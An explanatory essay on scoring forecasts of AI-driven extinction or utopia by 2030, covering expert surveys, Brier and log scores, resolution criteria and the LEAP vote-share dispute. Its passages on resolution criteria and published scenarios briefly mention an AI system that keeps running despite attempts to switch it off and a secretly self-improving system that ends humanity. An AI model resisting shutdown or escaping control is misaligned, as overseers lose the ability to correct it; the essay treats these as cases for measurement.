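# Forecasts of AI Utopia or Annihilation by 2030: Why They Are Hard to Evaluate and How to Score Them

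## What a forecast of utopia or annihilation by 2030 claims, and how a probability is scored

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to transform human life within a few years. The hopeful ones foresee very fast economic growth, cures for most diseases, and goods so cheap that few people need to work. Others foresee human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many attach a date, often 2030 or "the end of the decade". A dramatic-outcome forecast is a claim, with or without a probability, that one extreme outcome of AI will arrive by a stated date. To evaluate one, a reader has to work out what the forecaster claimed and, after that date, measure how well the claim fits what happened.

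Several such forecasts came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as people intend, agreed and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He said this was his own view, not the company's, and later said that the risk from today's models remained low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* recounts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), citing a news report, says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the probability at 70% within three years, assuming that nobody regulates the technology and the companies do not slow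 down together.

Of these claims, only Williams's estimate clearly comes due before 2030, and it applies only if his condition is met. Coxon's date also falls within that period, but he was describing what other people think could happen, and that description can be true even if the event never happens. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. According to the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article, however, Anthropic researchers estimate a risk of more than 10% "this decade", which moves his deadline forward by about six years. A reader who relied on that summary would score his forecast at the end of 2030, with more than half of the ten years remaining.

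### Predictions, probabilities and scenarios

A prediction is a statement that something will happen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes close to making one when he calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. If a prediction has a date and the event has not happened by then, the prediction was wrong. Most public statements lack something needed for this test. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, spoke of "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". His statement gives neither a number nor a date, so it is hard to think of anything that could contradict it.

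A probability claims less than a flat prediction. Someone who puts extinction at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely, so survival would not refute them. Such a number is often called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though speakers differ on what counts and by when. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, made a weaker claim still. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He seems to have been calling 10% a permissible guess rather than giving it as his own estimate.

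A scenario is a detailed story of how events unfold, and its writers may not mean it as a forecast. The Centre for Future Generations designed its scenarios of advanced AI to help policymakers think through decisions, so the fair test is whether they did help. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true. Readers of AI 2027, the best-known scenario of this type, have to decide whether to judge it by its outline or by every step.

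Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says more generally in the same Scripps News piece that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public argument about AI is full of bold claims but seldom ends in a precise forecast that could turn out false, so they asked a fixed panel for numerical forecasts.

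### How far the published probabilities differ

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), one of the most careful attempts to estimate the probability of extinction by 2030. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The rest were experts on AI and other sources of catastrophic risk. The institute has reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the numbers. Her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the institute's version is almost certainly right. Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for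 good arguments. For dates after 2030, they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. The median AI expert put it at 0.02%, or one in 5,000, which is 200 times as high. For 2100, the figures were 0.38% and 3%, about eight times apart. Months of debate changed few participants' minds and barely narrowed the gap, even though participants could earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The expert median is based on 29 people. Readers who discussed the announcement noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters,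 and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. These facts don't show that the experts were wrong, but the median describes a narrower group than "AI experts" suggests.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

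The newest figures comparable with the XPT's come from LEAP, a panel described by Murphy and colleagues that began in 2025 with 339 experts. In the May and June 2026 wave, the panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using the XPT's 10% threshold, but did not estimate the probability of extinction. They answered under different assumptions about AI progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow case, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

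| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

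The Forecasting Research Institute says risk is roughly five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. A 23% figure for rapid progress from an earlier wave can't serve as the probability needed to combine the two cases into one number, because panelists were estimating what share of the panel would later pick the rapid description as the best match. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

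The other much-quoted number of 2026 is far higher and comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. In September 2026 it published answers collected more than 18 months earlier, in December 2024. Respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, adds that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about one in ten replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The question has no deadline, so a researcher could answer 10% and still think extinction by 2030 all but impossible. The survey therefore doesn't directly measure expectations for 2030, and its 10% and the XPT's one in a million are answers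 to different questions.

Experts' answers also varied widely around the median. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers to that question ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question, word for word, to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement with the experts is not independent evidence. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or similar sources, and Kauk thinks they probably repeat published human estimates. The models' answers also vary much less than the experts', so people who ask chatbots for the odds will see more agreement than exists among experts.

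Fewer forecasts put numbers on abundance than on annihilation. In June and July 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the benefits of AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% lately, and gives a one in ten chance of 10% growth or more. The typical forecast for global life satisfaction hardly moves from its 2025 level of 5.44 out of 10. That is a good future, but few people would call it utopia, and the growth forecast is for 2050 rather than 2030. Earlier in the year the experts gave an average 11% chance that AI will matter as much by 2040 as the rise of humans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Such a change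 could be wonderful or terrible. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that many optimists and pessimists gave some weight to the opposite extreme.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Write *y* for the probability the forecaster states, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

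Brier score = (*y* − *x*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With *y* as the probability given to the event, the log score is ln *y* if the event happens and ln(1 − *y*) if it does not. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity.

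Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability they actually hold. They are strictly proper, in fact, since any other report does worse in expectation. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when meteorologists wanted to reward honest forecasts, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability *p* but states *y*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *y*)²; with probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the score is *y*². The expected score is therefore

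*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*² = *y*² − 2*py* + *p* = (*y* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says. The term before it is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero only when *y* = *p*. A forecaster who believes 10% and says 10% expects a score of 0.09. Saying 90% to get attention raises the expected score to 0.73, and saying 0% to sound sensible raises it to 0.10.

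Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One example is the plain gap between *y* and *x*, without the square. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a score of 0.18 by honestly saying 10% and only 0.10 by saying 0%, so anyone who thinks extinction unlikely gets the best expected score by calling it impossible.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about the score itself. Witkowski and colleagues give the case of two people who put an event at 80% and 90% and compete for one prize. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Public argument about AI probably works more like this contest than like a scheme that pays forecasters by score, since people remember who predicted the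 outcome better than they remember who was off by ten points. That gives forecasters a reason to make high probabilities higher and low ones lower than they believe.

Calibration is a different test that applies to a set of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events they put at 10% happen about one time in ten, events they put at 60% about six times in ten, and so on. A calibrated forecaster may not be very informative. If 10 of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 50% on 20 questions, including all 10 that turn out yes, and 0% on the other 80. The second has a better average Brier score, 0.05 against 0.09, because they separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

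### A worked case

Suppose three people put the probability of human annihilation by the end of 2030 at 90%, 10% and 1%, and humanity is still here when 2031 begins. The middle columns give their scores. The last two give the scores they would have received if annihilation had happened.

| Forecast | Brier, survival | Log, survival | Brier, annihilation | Log, annihilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
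| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The forecaster at 90% does badly under either rule. The other two both do well, and their Brier scores differ by less than 0.01, though one thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. If the event had happened, their log scores would have differed widely and their Brier scores by a fairly small amount. The XPT superforecasters' forecast of one in a million would then have received a log score of −13.8.

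### What makes these forecasts hard to evaluate

Measuring calibration takes dozens of forecasts made at roughly the same probability, but each forecaster can be right or wrong only once about whether the world will end by 2030.

The event is also extreme and unprecedented, so forecasters have no past frequencies to constrain their estimates. Many of the considered estimates are close to zero. Forecasts in that range score almost the same if humanity survives, and people handle such small probabilities badly. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement discuss a public survey by the XPT's organisers, in which people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A staff member replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's own participants, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

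The probability also depends on how the outcome is defined. The XPT superforecasters' 2030 figure is a hundred times higher for "more than 10% of people dead" than for "fewer than 5,000 people left". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts put 18 of 24 separate AI risks above 10% by 2030 under a still looser definition, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. People use words like "catastrophe" and "doom" for all of these outcomes. "Utopia" is even less well defined, because the forecasters who promise it rarely say what level of income, health or contentment would count.

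Finally, annihilation would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The arithmetic in the right-hand columns of the table above is correct, but no one would ever carry it out. Every recorded score for an extinction forecast will come from a world in which extinction did not happen, and in that world the lowest stated probability always scores best, whether or not it was the most reasonable one.

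## Writing the question so that it can be settled

To score a forecast, somebody has to decide whether the event happened, using written rules called resolution criteria. Forecasters need to agree on these rules before the deadline, because afterwards each side will prefer the interpretation under which it was right. The claim "AI could kill us all before the decade ends" has no such rules. Turning it into a question that can be settled means deciding what counts as the event, how far AI has to be the cause, when the deadline falls, who judges, and on what evidence.

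### From a slogan to resolution criteria

A forecast that AI will "kill us all" is hard to settle because nobody could confirm that the last person had died, and if a few hundred people survived in a bunker, both sides could claim to have been right. The XPT avoids this by counting fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Its threshold for a catastrophe, 10% of humanity dead within five years, is easier to apply because enough people would survive to count the deaths. But a forecaster who predicts a catastrophe "by 2030" needs to say whether the deaths must start or pass 10% by then, since they could start in 2029 and pass 10% in 2032.

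It is harder to settle whether AI caused a disaster. Suppose terrorists release a virus that they designed with a chatbot's help. Some people would call that an AI catastrophe and others a terrorist attack. One question in the LEAP survey is a usable model for such cases. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. If someone solves one with AI's help, five mathematicians from the relevant field will decide by majority vote whether the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. A similar panel could vote on whether a disaster would probably have happened without AI. The virus would then count as an AI catastrophe if the panel decided that the terrorists probably could not have made it on their own.

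The deadline should be an exact date. "By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, and people disagree about whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030. Someone who thinks the danger is growing every month may place a large part of the total risk in that disputed year. Murphy and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "Dec 31, 2030".

They also specify who will judge the outcome and on what evidence. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems used to test AI, they name Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, as their source. If Epoch AI stops reporting results, at least three experts from outside the panel will decide. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will commission a test on the original set. Such fallbacks matter more for dramatic outcomes, because a disaster that killed 800 million people would probably also close some of the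 offices that count deaths.

With those decisions made, the slogan might become this question: "By the end of 31 December 2030, will a disaster have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and will at least three of five named experts agree that it probably would not have happened without AI? Deaths will be counted using United Nations estimates or, failing those, the best surviving national records." People who disagree about AI could accept this wording.

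The choice of threshold can affect a forecast more than anything the forecasters know. In spring 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives their median forecasts for 2030: a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity, and an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe. The organisers counted a disaster as moderate if it led a head of state, a minister or a senior security official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. This is easy to check but sets no minimum amount of harm, so one minister's worried remark could be enough, provided that people agreed to call the event a disaster. Only five or six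 people answered each question on average, so both figures are rough, but the gap between them comes mostly from the definitions.

### What "doom" and "utopia" leave open

People use "doom" both for extinction and for a permanent loss of human control. The AI Impacts survey joined the two with an "or", so its result can't be split between them. A researcher who put 1% on extinction and 4% on loss of control would have given the same 5% as one who put all of it on extinction. When the survey of 2,778 researchers appeared in January 2024, headline writers left out loss of control and reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

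Loss of control is much harder to turn into criteria than extinction. A judge on 1 January 2031 could see that people had lost control, but not whether the loss was permanent. People can also lose control gradually. The workshop's organisers wrote four stories of the world in 2030, and in one of them, "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to AI systems from 2026. Around 2028 life starts to get worse for reasons that hardly anyone understands. By 2030 the population is falling sharply, but few people know it, and a judge who relied on published figures would have no reason to suspect anything was wrong. Under the XPT's criteria, humanity would have survived and there might not yet have been a catastrophe, though most people who talk about doom would say that it had arrived.

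A question writer can replace "permanent" with something visible by the deadline, such as whether an AI system has kept running for a year on computers that its owners and at least one government have tried to switch off. That test would detect an open revolt but not a gradual one.

Utopia is even harder to define than annihilation, which can be measured by counting people. Those who promise abundance mean different things by it. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, on a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in the developing world, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, on one day curing all disease. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk agreeing that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030. Growth is the easiest to check, though statistical offices publish the figures months late and revise them for years. A forecast that all disease will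 be cured is close to impossible to fulfil, since a single untreatable illness would refute it. Some people would count the disappearance of jobs as a good outcome, and others as a disaster.

The benefits expected of an AI utopia need not arrive together. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of planning scenarios for the British civil service, includes one called "Take-Off" in which the economy grows substantially while AI systems that don't behave as intended pose severe risks. A question that defined utopia by growth alone could count that world as a success.

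Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about which worlds are good, far more than they would about whether it is bad for 10% of humanity to die. In another of the workshop's stories, "Gatekeeper", an international organisation owns the only superintelligent system, uses it to produce science and software for everyone, and supports a global agreement that prevents rivals. Some readers would call that utopia, and others would think it gives one body far too much power.

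One way around this is to ask about milestones instead of labels such as "utopia." Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two detailed futures for 2035, described as neither predictions nor endorsements, along with Metaculus questions tied to key steps toward them. Forecasts of those steps can be scored even if people disagree about what to call the outcome.

### Outcomes that exclude each other and leave nothing out

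A forecaster who spreads probability over several outcomes needs a list from which exactly one will happen. If two happen, or none does, nobody can compute a log score.

Leaving out the ordinary outcomes between utopia and annihilation does the most damage. Suppose a person sees a 2% chance of annihilation by the end of 2030, a 3% chance of utopia and a 95% chance of something in between. If a pollster offers only the two extremes and the person keeps the same proportions, they will answer 40% for annihilation and 60% for utopia. Both figures are twenty times too high, and readers couldn't tell from the result.

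A simple way to build a sound list is to put the outcomes in order and let the first one that fits win:

1. Fewer than 5,000 people are alive.
2. If not, a disaster has killed more than 10% of humanity.
3. If not, the world has met every one of the agreed measures of abundance.
4. If not, anything else.

Every possible outcome in 2030 fits exactly one line. Most of the probability will usually belong on the last line, which forecasters can divide further, for instance by how fast the economy has grown.

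Few published sets of AI futures work like this, mainly because their writers had other purposes.

| Set | Futures for 2030 | Mildest future | Could the real 2030 fit several, or none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred, 2023 | 4 | Society deliberately limits AI | Yes, none |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 5 | Progress slows and few firms adopt AI | Yes, either |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | AI is a capable assistant | No, because a vote picks the best match |

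According to Aldred, the workshop's organisers considered two uncertainties. One was how fast AI would advance and whether one developer or several would lead. The other was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate. Besides the two worlds already described, they wrote "The Pause Perdures", in which society caps AI at about the level of GPT-5, and "Crash on Takeoff", in which a company secretly lets a system improve itself and humanity is extinct by 2030. None of the scenarios describes a 2030 in which companies keep competing, AI keeps improving and nothing goes badly wrong, or one in which progress stalls without anyone choosing to stop it.

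The organisers used the four worlds to look for events and policies that might make one or another more likely, and the report gives no probability for any of them. The fact that one of the four ends in extinction does not imply a 25% chance of extinction. The same workshop's estimate for a disaster far short of extinction was only 2%, which shows how little weight the extinction world received.

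The UK Government Office for Science deliberately gives its scenarios no probabilities. It wants officials to test a policy against each scenario, treats estimates of likelihood as outside its scope, and says the scenarios are not predictions. It first made such a set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties, each with two extreme ends, gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. A set chosen for variety will tend to overrepresent unusual futures.

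The office updated the set in June 2026, adding a sixth uncertainty and keeping much the same method. None of the five scenarios includes extinction or utopia. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five, and it assumes that the British government does nothing in response, so the scenarios can't be right or wrong in the way that a forecast can.

The office does group its scenarios by how capable AI becomes, which is closer to a usable list. AI either outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or beats experts at virtually all of them. With a judge and a rule for borderline cases, forecasters could put probabilities on those levels. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, includes scenarios in which capability plateaus, a kind of future that the 2023 workshop left out.

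### A vote share reported as a probability

The LEAP researchers did take care to write a question that somebody could settle, and then reported the answer as something else. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, they gave panelists three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- In "slow progress", AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes make coffee slowly and with occasional help.
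- In "moderate progress", AI handles almost all software jobs of up to five days.
- In "rapid progress", no freelance programmer can outperform AI, which also writes prize-worthy novels and cuts years of research to months or days.

The descriptions concern what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people use it. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each one was. The question can be settled because the institute will put the choice to the panel in December 2030, or to a similar group if the panel no longer exists. The average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

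The report of 10 November 2025 presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement left out "most closely" and spoke of a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected within days to the missing qualifier and the choice of scenarios, and later that month to the word "chance" itself. By 2 December the institute had changed both texts, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid".

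For example, an election forecaster may expect a candidate to take 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. No one can work out the 90% from the 55% alone. Likewise, Bouchard points out that a panelist who is barely confident that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" writes the same 30% as one who is almost certain of it.

The relation between the two numbers can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that a panelist gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it if it did not. The expected vote share is

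*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If everyone votes correctly, *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the share equals *p*. Otherwise the share and *p* match only by coincidence. The blogger titotal works through a case with a panel of 57 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 49 of the 57 to choose "rapid" if it happens and about 11 if it does not. The expected vote is then about 20 people, or 35%. This answer minimises expected squared error, the rule LEAP uses for point estimates. If the rule used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 11 people, or about 20%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

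The formula also works in reverse. If a panelist expected the same voting pattern and answered 23%, their own probability of rapid progress would be only about 5.5%. If they trusted everyone to vote correctly, the same answer would mean a probability of 23%. Readers can't distinguish these two cases from the published average.

Few panelists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, later said he had taken it to mean the chance that a scenario would win the vote, and a footnote in the report had described it in much the same way. titotal thinks the result will always need a caveat, because nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. That seems right, since the institute could not change what the panelists had understood by correcting its wording afterwards.

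According to titotal, the authors defended their design by saying they wanted something they could score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, gave the example of a stubborn man called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes yields a useful answer that researchers can reward for accuracy, and reciprocal scoring uses the same idea. Karger added that this problem had little effect on any of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted much of this but replied that one number can't distinguish a panelist who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely from one who thinks the panel votes at random.

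The other dispute was about the bottom of the scale. Bouchard argued that "slow" already describes something close to human-level AI, so people who expected stagnation had no option that matched their view, and that starting the scale so high may raise everyone's answers. For comparison, Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Murphy answered that under a "best match" rule any disappointing 2030 counts as "slow", that the panelists could be trusted to see this, and that more scenarios would make a long survey longer. Murphy also said that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, noted that panelists gave "slow" only 28%, which hardly suggests that they saw it as a high bar, but he conceded that an option below all three might have been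 better.

Bouchard replied that results from one wording can't show how much the wording mattered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations".

Murphy is right that the three options cover everything, but one of them includes both stagnation and large gains, so we can't tell from the 28% how many panelists expected a stall. The original report described "slow" as a plateau near current levels, while Bouchard read the same text as nearly human-level AI. Events have since weakened Bouchard's case on software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that by February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. This result has no bearing on household robots, and the Government Office for Science, which cites it, warns that it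 does not mean equal ability in real work.

Titotal proposes asking panelists how likely each scenario is, how likely each is to win the panel's vote, and what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it came. The Forecasting Research Institute could score the last two answers in 2030, and the first would show what people believe. For LEAP's other broad question, on whether AI will matter as much as electricity or the rise of humans, panelists gave their probabilities directly. They gave an average chance of 32% to an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution, but this forecast will never be scored because the institute considers the question too subjective to settle. The institute has since asked panelists for their timelines to rapid progress.

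### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

Sometimes the forecaster has supplied a date and a description but no criteria, and someone else has to write them. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, turns this into something checkable. No examiner can compare a machine with a Nobel laureate across every field, so the post works from Amodei's longer description of powerful AI to the work that such systems could take over:

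- all or virtually all of the research and development of AI itself;
- virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to do perhaps a quarter of that work in America at once.

If AI systems clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. Automated AI research should be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

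Redwood Research also had to supply a probability. Anthropic wrote "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%, while Amodei has at other times said only that such systems "could" arrive. The post assumes Anthropic meant about 50%. If it meant 25%, a miss in 2027 would count much less against the company. The post's own estimate is about 6%.

It also sets out what would have to happen on the way if Anthropic were right, largely by compressing the timeline of AI 2027.

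| By | What AI systems inside the company could do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Complete most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Complete most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development |

A number can be easy to check and still be only loosely related to what people care about. Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true, though with complications, and thought it a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster at a time when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

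As of October 2026, the prediction has almost nine months to run. The main argument for 6% was that AI was improving too slowly. Based on METR's trend, Redwood Research expected systems to succeed half the time on tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 12 hours in February. For comparison with the table, the post suggests halving METR's figures, because real engineering work inside a company is harder than test tasks. That gives six hours, a little short of the working day required for March. So early in the year AI was well ahead of the trend behind the 6% but slightly behind the path on which Anthropic would be right. Repeating the calculation now would probably give more than 6%. The later steps are far more demanding, though, and most of the evidence on them is inside the companies. If a company keeps its strongest system for internal use, outsiders may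 not learn whether the prediction came true until after July 2027.

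## Stating confidence when the likeliest outcomes lie at opposite extremes

A forecaster with a sound list of outcomes and an exact deadline still has to say how likely each outcome is. Journalists and readers often want a single number instead, such as an average or an expected year. That does little harm for tomorrow's temperature, because the most likely values lie close together and the average falls among them. But some people who fear AI also hope for a great deal from it, so their most likely outcomes lie at opposite extremes. Such a forecast is bimodal, with most of the probability on two widely separated outcomes and little between them, and no single number summarises it well.

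### Averaging annihilation and utopia

Take a forecaster who gives annihilation by the end of 2030 a 30% chance, utopia 40%, and everything in between 30%. An average needs a scale, so let annihilation count as 0, a middling world as 50 and utopia as 100. Her average is then

0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 55

If a forecaster sums up her view as "55 out of 100", people will picture a world slightly better than middling. But she gives that sort of world only 30% and splits the other 70% between the two extremes. The median, the point where she reaches half of her probability when counting up from the worst outcome, is also the middling world. The mode, her single likeliest outcome, is utopia, but people who heard only that would not guess that she sees almost a one in three chance of everyone dying.

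A much calmer forecaster who gives 2% to annihilation, 86% to the middling world and 12% to utopia would have the same average, 55, and the same median, the middling world. The two would want very different policies, and their log scores would differ widely whatever happened.

| Outcome at the end of 2030 | Bimodal forecast | Its log score | Calm forecast | Its log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annihilation | 30% | −1.20 | 2% | −3.91 |
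| Something in between | 30% | −1.20 | 86% | −0.15 |
| Utopia | 40% | −0.92 | 12% | −2.12 |

If they had published only their averages, nobody could have told them apart.

The scale is also arbitrary. Most people would say that the gap between an ordinary world and everyone dying is much larger than the gap between an ordinary world and utopia. If annihilation counts as −500, her average drops to −95 and his to 45. An average like this may help someone make a decision, but it combines how likely each outcome is with how good or bad it is, so readers can't recover the probabilities from it.

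Averages across people have similar problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried group gave 20% for 2100, and its sceptical group gave 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10%, which neither group would accept. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, but one superforecaster put it at 10%. With 88 answers, that forecast alone raises the mean to at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median. A reporter could attribute either the mean or the median to "the average superforecaster".

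The forecaster should publish the whole distribution instead of a sentence about being "cautiously optimistic". For four ordered outcomes, that means four probabilities that add up to 100%, which take up no more space.

### Expected dates

A forecaster who thinks today's methods will either produce superhuman AI very soon or stall for decades might put 45% on 2029, 15% on 2040 and 40% on 2070. Her most likely year is 2029, her median is 2040 and her mean is 2047. A newspaper could report any of these as the year she "expects" superhuman AI, even though she gives 2047 no chance. *AI 2027*, for instance, takes its title from the year its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians.

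The mean has another problem when the event may never happen. Suppose the forecaster becomes more sceptical and moves 10 percentage points from 2070 to "never". Her most likely year and her median stay the same, but she no longer has a mean, because "never" is not a date. If a reporter leaves out the 10% and averages the rest, the result is about 2044, three years earlier than her previous mean, even though she has become more doubtful.

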